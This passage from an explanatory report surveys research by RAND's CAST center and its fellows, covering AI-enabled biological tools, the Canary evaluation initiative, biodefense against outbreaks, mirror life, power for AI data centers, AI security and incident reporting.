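These details can change what a result means for policy. If a model beats five students who had an hour and no internet access, that is weak evidence that it could help a trained biologist. A fair comparison can be expensive, though, because experts must be paid and few people may be qualified to take the hardest tests. A checklist doesn't lower that cost, but it lets readers see where a developer did less than a fair comparison requires.

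### How fellows worked with others

All of these papers had several authors. Kulp worked on the 2024 chip paper with established RAND staff, including the physicist Daniel Gonzales. Gonzales is a senior scientist who also teaches at RAND's graduate school and studies technology for the Department of War, according to RAND's *Daniel Gonzales*. Kulp's 2025 chip paper grew out of a workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It includes a note that Kulp's views were his own and not those of RAND or its sponsors, so fellows could publish on policy without speaking for the institute. The verification paper had three authors from RAND, one from the University of Bristol and one from a research institute that works on AI verification.

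RAND researcher Lennart Heim co-wrote the 2024 chip paper and the verification paper with Kulp, and later a paper with Wei on reporting harms from AI. This suggests that fellows could build lasting working relationships with RAND's own researchers, though it does not show that Heim officially mentored either fellow.

Wei's other publications suggest that fellows had a good deal of freedom. In 2024, during the fellowship, Wei and three co-authors published a study of regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their advantage. That same year, Senator Cruz accused RAND of helping AI companies do much the same thing. Wei also contributed to work on the infrastructure that AI agents need, and to a survey of local US officials' views on AI. Kulp turned to more practical work, and MATS describes him as starting to build and test prototypes of secure computing systems.

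These papers may not be typical of fellows' work. A fellow who spent most of the year briefing officials or writing private memos could have been just as useful to RAND while leaving almost no public record.

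## What RAND CAST has studied since the 2025 merger

The merger widened the range of areas fellows research. In October 2026, RAND listed eight focus areas on the center's page and briefly defined each. The last column of the table below gives the policy question each definition implies.

| Research area | What it covers | Policy question |
|---|---|---|
| AI Analysts | AI systems that can do the center's own research | Can policy research keep up with AI without becoming less reliable? |
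| AI and Energy | AI's demand for electricity | Where will the power for data centers come from? |
| AIxBio | Capabilities and risks where AI meets biotechnology | How can governments and companies prevent misuse without blocking useful science? |
| AI Security | Protecting frontier AI systems, and AI's own hacking abilities | How can developers keep their models out of the hands of spies and criminals? |
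| Bioresilience | Detecting, containing and surviving biological catastrophes | What should governments buy or build before an outbreak? |
| Compute | How much computing frontier AI needs | How can governments use control over chips as a policy tool? |
| Mirror Biology | Research that could lead to "mirror life" | How can countries stop anyone from creating it? |
| Technology Policy and Governance | Specific legal and policy options | Which rules would work in practice? |

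The merger combined the TASP Center's work on AI policy and testing with the Meselson Center's research on mirror life, surviving outbreaks and protecting AI systems from attackers.

A TASP Center team used to study the geopolitics of AGI. RAND now covers that subject in a separate center under Joel Predd, and it is not one of the eight areas. A fellow who wants to study whether AI could start a war might find more colleagues there. In an article featured in RAND's merger newsletter, four researchers examined six ways AI might lead to war and judged them unlikely to trigger a major war directly.

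RAND staff did most of the research described below, so it shows work a fellow could join rather than what fellows have done. Kevin Wei, a fellow until 2025, is the only author known to have held the fellowship, but others may have too, because RAND's summaries usually name authors without giving their positions.

### AI and biological weapons

Much of the public debate about AI and biological weapons concerns chatbots that could give a novice expert advice. Another concern is specialized biological tools, which are models trained on biological data to help scientists with work such as designing proteins or vaccines. In *Global Risk Index*, a presentation from RAND's European arm, Zakaria (2026) described these tools as "a different threat surface" from large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

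RAND worked with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools. The researchers screened more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced for detailed analysis. They used four criteria: what a tool can do, how someone might misuse it, how easy it is to obtain and how mature it is. They rated 13 tools "red", meaning a high priority for reducing risk, and 15 "amber", meaning that each needs its own review.

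Of the 57 tools, 13 were rated red, or nearly a quarter. The share among all biological tools is probably much lower, because the researchers chose the most capable ones. The 13 also exclude any dangerous tools among the more than 1,000 that did not get a detailed assessment.

Many of the highest-risk tools are fully open source. That helps legitimate scientists, but developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The index therefore recommends assessing tools for potential misuse before anyone builds or releases them, and funding safeguards for models and data.

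An index like this goes out of date quickly. RAND is developing a continuously updated version, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. It will publish summaries and give the detailed assessments to trusted governments. This seems sensible, because a detailed public ranking of dangerous tools could help people who want to cause harm choose one. RAND also plans a calculator for developers to rate their own tools, though its value will depend on whether developers answer honestly and are willing to adopt voluntary safeguards. RAND does not identify anyone who worked on the index or the observatory as a fellow.

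Biological tools usually take expertise to operate, which offers some protection against misuse. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven frontier language models to see whether AI agents could weaken that protection by operating the tools for a novice. Many scored about 80 percent when asked which tool performs a particular function, but all seven did worse when the question described a realistic research task.

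In two case studies, the agents could operate biological tools, but most did so inconsistently. They often mishandled data or made mistakes when working without help. Giving them more biological information did not reliably improve the results, so even an expert might struggle to predict which instructions would work.

Models that the public cannot download often refused the riskier requests, or a filter blocked them. These safeguards protect the public less if someone can get similar help from a model that anyone can download and modify. But the study tested only simple tasks covering the first steps in using a tool, so it is not evidence that an agent could design a weapon. The authors' biographies describe them as research scientists, assistants, adjuncts and other staff, and none as a fellow.

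### Canary and the testing of frontier models

The agent study received money through The Audacious Project, a philanthropic program housed at the conference organization TED. The program also funds *Canary*, a joint initiative of RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. RAND contributes experience in policy research, and METR contributes technical expertise in evaluating autonomous AI.

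Canary develops testing methods, uses them to look for dangerous capabilities and shares the findings with developers and policymakers. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) set a goal that by 2027, rigorous safety tests would be available for any new AI system before its release. Canary is a research project, so it can't require a company to use its tests or delay a model that does badly.

In a July 2026 interview, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, center director Sella Nevo said that AI models "couldn't really do much" when RAND began evaluating them three years earlier. According to Nevo, they can now design potentially concerning biological products and have them made through cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, without a person's involvement. Nevo also said models were getting closer to being able to synthesize pathogens on their own. These summaries indicate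 rapid progress, though they don't include the underlying results.

Nevo also said that testing models as agents had revealed abilities that earlier tests missed. A reassuring result may therefore reflect a weak test rather than a safe model. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (Paskov, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the meaning of a result depends on design choices that testers often leave unstated.

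Old tests can also hide progress. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of answers. It found that many tasks no longer provided useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real-world risk, so a small rise in a model's average score could conceal an important change. RAND's summary does not call any of the five authors a fellow, and all five also worked on the agent study.

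In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), they would limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect signs of misuse and deter potential attackers. RAND counts public health preparedness as deterrence, presumably because an attack is less attractive if the target can contain the outbreak.

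The lead author, Steph Guerra, who is a senior research resident and not a fellow, told Axios that AI's biological abilities were advancing "really fast" but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Guerra wants to restrict the most sensitive biological data to legitimate scientists while producing more data for medical research. But biology benefits from open data, and someone would have to decide who counts as legitimate.

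A mentored project in this field could be quite technical. Through the MATS research program, Byron Cohen, an AI and biosecurity resident at RAND, offers projects on detecting biological threats, tracing their source and speeding up the design of treatments. Participants can largely choose their own project but must do the technical work independently, with two half-hour meetings a week. RAND CAST's own fellowship may work differently.

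### Surviving a catastrophic outbreak

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the United States could use equipment to protect its people until vaccines or drugs arrived. The researchers considered three kinds of pathogen and did the work at the Meselson Center before the merger.

A "fast" pathogen spreads rapidly through the air from person to person. The study recommends stockpiling reusable respirators for the vital workforce, the people who keep services such as hospitals, transport, water and power running. It also recommends equipment to clean the air in their workplaces at a rate equivalent to replacing it 2.5 times an hour.

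A "silent" pathogen infects much of the population before anyone shows symptoms, so people might not put on respirators until it was too late. The study proposes adding an early-warning system that could detect both known and unfamiliar pathogens. Every day, the system would analyze genetic material in wastewater from ten major international airports and in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers.

A "saturating" pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment, so people could not wait out the outbreak indoors. They might need sealed suits outdoors and shelters with filtered air, kept at a higher pressure than the air outside so that contaminated air cannot leak in. For this type of pathogen, the study recommends prototypes and basic research rather than large purchases.

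Patel and colleagues concluded that physical defenses against all three were plausible. They assumed a nearly worst-case pathogen but also a nearly best-case response, in which officials act quickly and most people cooperate. That is a reasonable way to test whether the equipment could work, but it doesn't show whether a real government would buy enough of it or whether people would use it.

*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost and performance of three warning systems: monitoring patterns of symptoms, using wearable sensors and sampling the environment. In the models, environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest, followed by wearable sensors, but both lost their advantage against highly transmissible pathogens. This is some support for the airport plan, though a silent pathogen that also spread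 very quickly would be a hard case. RAND's summaries do not identify any author of either study as a fellow. Two of the center's leaders, Nevo and Henry Willis, co-wrote the second study.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but life uses only one. Natural DNA is right-handed and natural proteins are left-handed. Scientists can already make some mirror-image molecules. Mirror life would consist entirely of such molecules, and its most likely form is a mirror bacterium.

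RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), an overview of the center's project, explains that immune systems, predators and most medicines work against natural-handed organisms. Mirror bacteria might evade all of these defenses, spread through the environment and irreversibly harm people, animals and plants.

Nobody has created mirror life, and doing so would require major scientific advances, but experts estimate that it could become possible within the next few decades. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop it was growing, BBC Science Focus reported. Some of the relevant research has medical value, because mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body and could make useful drugs. A ban on all mirror molecules would therefore hold back medical research, while a ban on mirror organisms alone would still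 allow much of the research needed to create them.

RAND began working on the subject at the Meselson Center, where it used forecasts of scientific milestones to inform its research. In July 2026, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues published a prevention strategy for the United States. They argue that governments can't wait for harm to appear before regulating, as they often do with new technologies, because there may be few warning signs and it could already be too late to contain the first successful experiment.

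The strategy calls for cooperation with scientific rivals, especially China. A mirror organism could threaten every country regardless of who made it, so rivals share an interest in preventing one. The strategy also calls for the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying, and to be open about related research, because secrecy could start a race to develop mirror life.

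Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that some people may think the danger is exaggerated or hope to control mirror life as a weapon, and cooperation with such people would be harder. Their plan relies partly on monitoring, although they find few reliable early warning signs. They treat the scientific warnings as sufficient reason to plan, so the report is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts those warnings.

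Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, argue that governments should explain the issue to the public before misconceptions spread. They recommend that governments use accessible language, choose analogies carefully and be open about the risks. It is unclear from RAND's summaries whether any fellows helped write either paper.

### Power for AI data centers

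In its energy work, RAND studies how the United States could supply enough electricity for AI by 2030. *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), a summary of the center's grid study, starts with 66 barriers to expanding the power supply. The researchers narrowed these to 17 that the federal government could help address by 2030, then estimated the possible gains in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

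| Problem | Example of a solution | Estimated gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow permits | Simpler reviews and energy projects on federal land | 16–54 GW |
| Slow and costly grid connections | Letting new power sources use spare capacity at existing connections | 65–130 GW |
| Underused transmission lines | Incentives for technology that gets more out of existing lines | 0–7 GW or slightly more |
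| Too little supplemental power | Rules that encourage data centers to use their own generators in emergencies | 11–106 GW |

The four ranges add up to between 92 and 297 GW, but the researchers stress that the solutions depend on one another. Faster permits, for example, will not help much if new power plants then wait years for a grid connection. The gain from supplemental power is especially uncertain, and much of it would come from using backup generators more flexibly rather than from building power plants. Data centers would also have to share any new capacity with other customers.

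A later report in the same series, *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026), compared possible data center sites. It found that most had moderate potential and ranked two sites in Texas and one in Missouri highest. RAND stressed the value of reusing existing infrastructure. RAND describes the seven people who wrote the grid study as researchers and does not identify any of them as a fellow.

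### Protecting AI systems

In the July interview, Nevo called cyberattacks "the most imminent risk" from AI, though not the worst possible one. AI can help defenders as well as attackers, but Nevo expects attackers to benefit more in the near term. Nevo said that models able to break into an entire business network without skilled human help could become widely available in the following year.

RAND CAST also studies how to protect AI itself. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Nevo said the center had given the US government and frontier AI companies recommendations for data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, but did not say how many companies had followed the advice.

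Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. The experts rated a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI most important, and a shared library of security tools and guidance most cost-effective. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked high on both measures, second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

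Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers. Its staff helped design the interviews and workshop, and some of the recommendations could expand its market. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. That is a good safeguard, but the case for more security testing would be stronger if it came from people who don't sell it. The paper lists the authors' employers but not their job titles, so it is unclear whether any of the RAND authors was a fellow.

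A fellow working on AI security would join a fairly large group. RAND described two research teams with more than 15 people in total when it advertised for someone to lead that work.

### AI that does policy research

The AI Analysts area aims to use AI to do the center's research at "machine speed and scale". RAND has published little about how this works, but one example is the center's report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote most of the first draft, while the human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text.

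The report found that forecasts of when AGI will arrive had moved earlier across several methods. Prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s, while a large 2023 survey of experts, already old when the report came out, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials use forecasts to prepare for several possible futures instead of planning around one date. They also suggest triggers for changing plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

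The report credits its human reviewers and editors at length, which suggests that the AI-drafted text still needed expert checking. If the center automates more of its research, fellows may spend less time summarizing literature and more time testing an AI system's claims. The authors' biographies do not describe any of them as a fellow.

### A former fellow's work in 2026

The chip controls and verification methods that Gabriel Kulp studied fit the Compute area. Technology Policy and Governance continues the work of a TASP Center team. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), by Wei and Lennart Heim, fits this second area and considers how governments should collect information when AI causes harm or nearly does.

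Wei and Heim reviewed existing research to develop a framework for designing such systems. They define an incident as an event that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment. Including near misses could help a regulator learn about a dangerous fault before anyone gets hurt. It would also produce many more reports, and companies might disagree about what counts as a near miss.

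The paper appeared in the proceedings of a major AI conference, and RAND posted it in April 2026, after Wei's fellowship ended. Wei may have done some of the work as a fellow, given the usual delay before publication, but Wei and Heim list only affiliations with RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. There appears to be no public list of research by the center's current fellows, so it's hard to know how many work in each of the eight areas.
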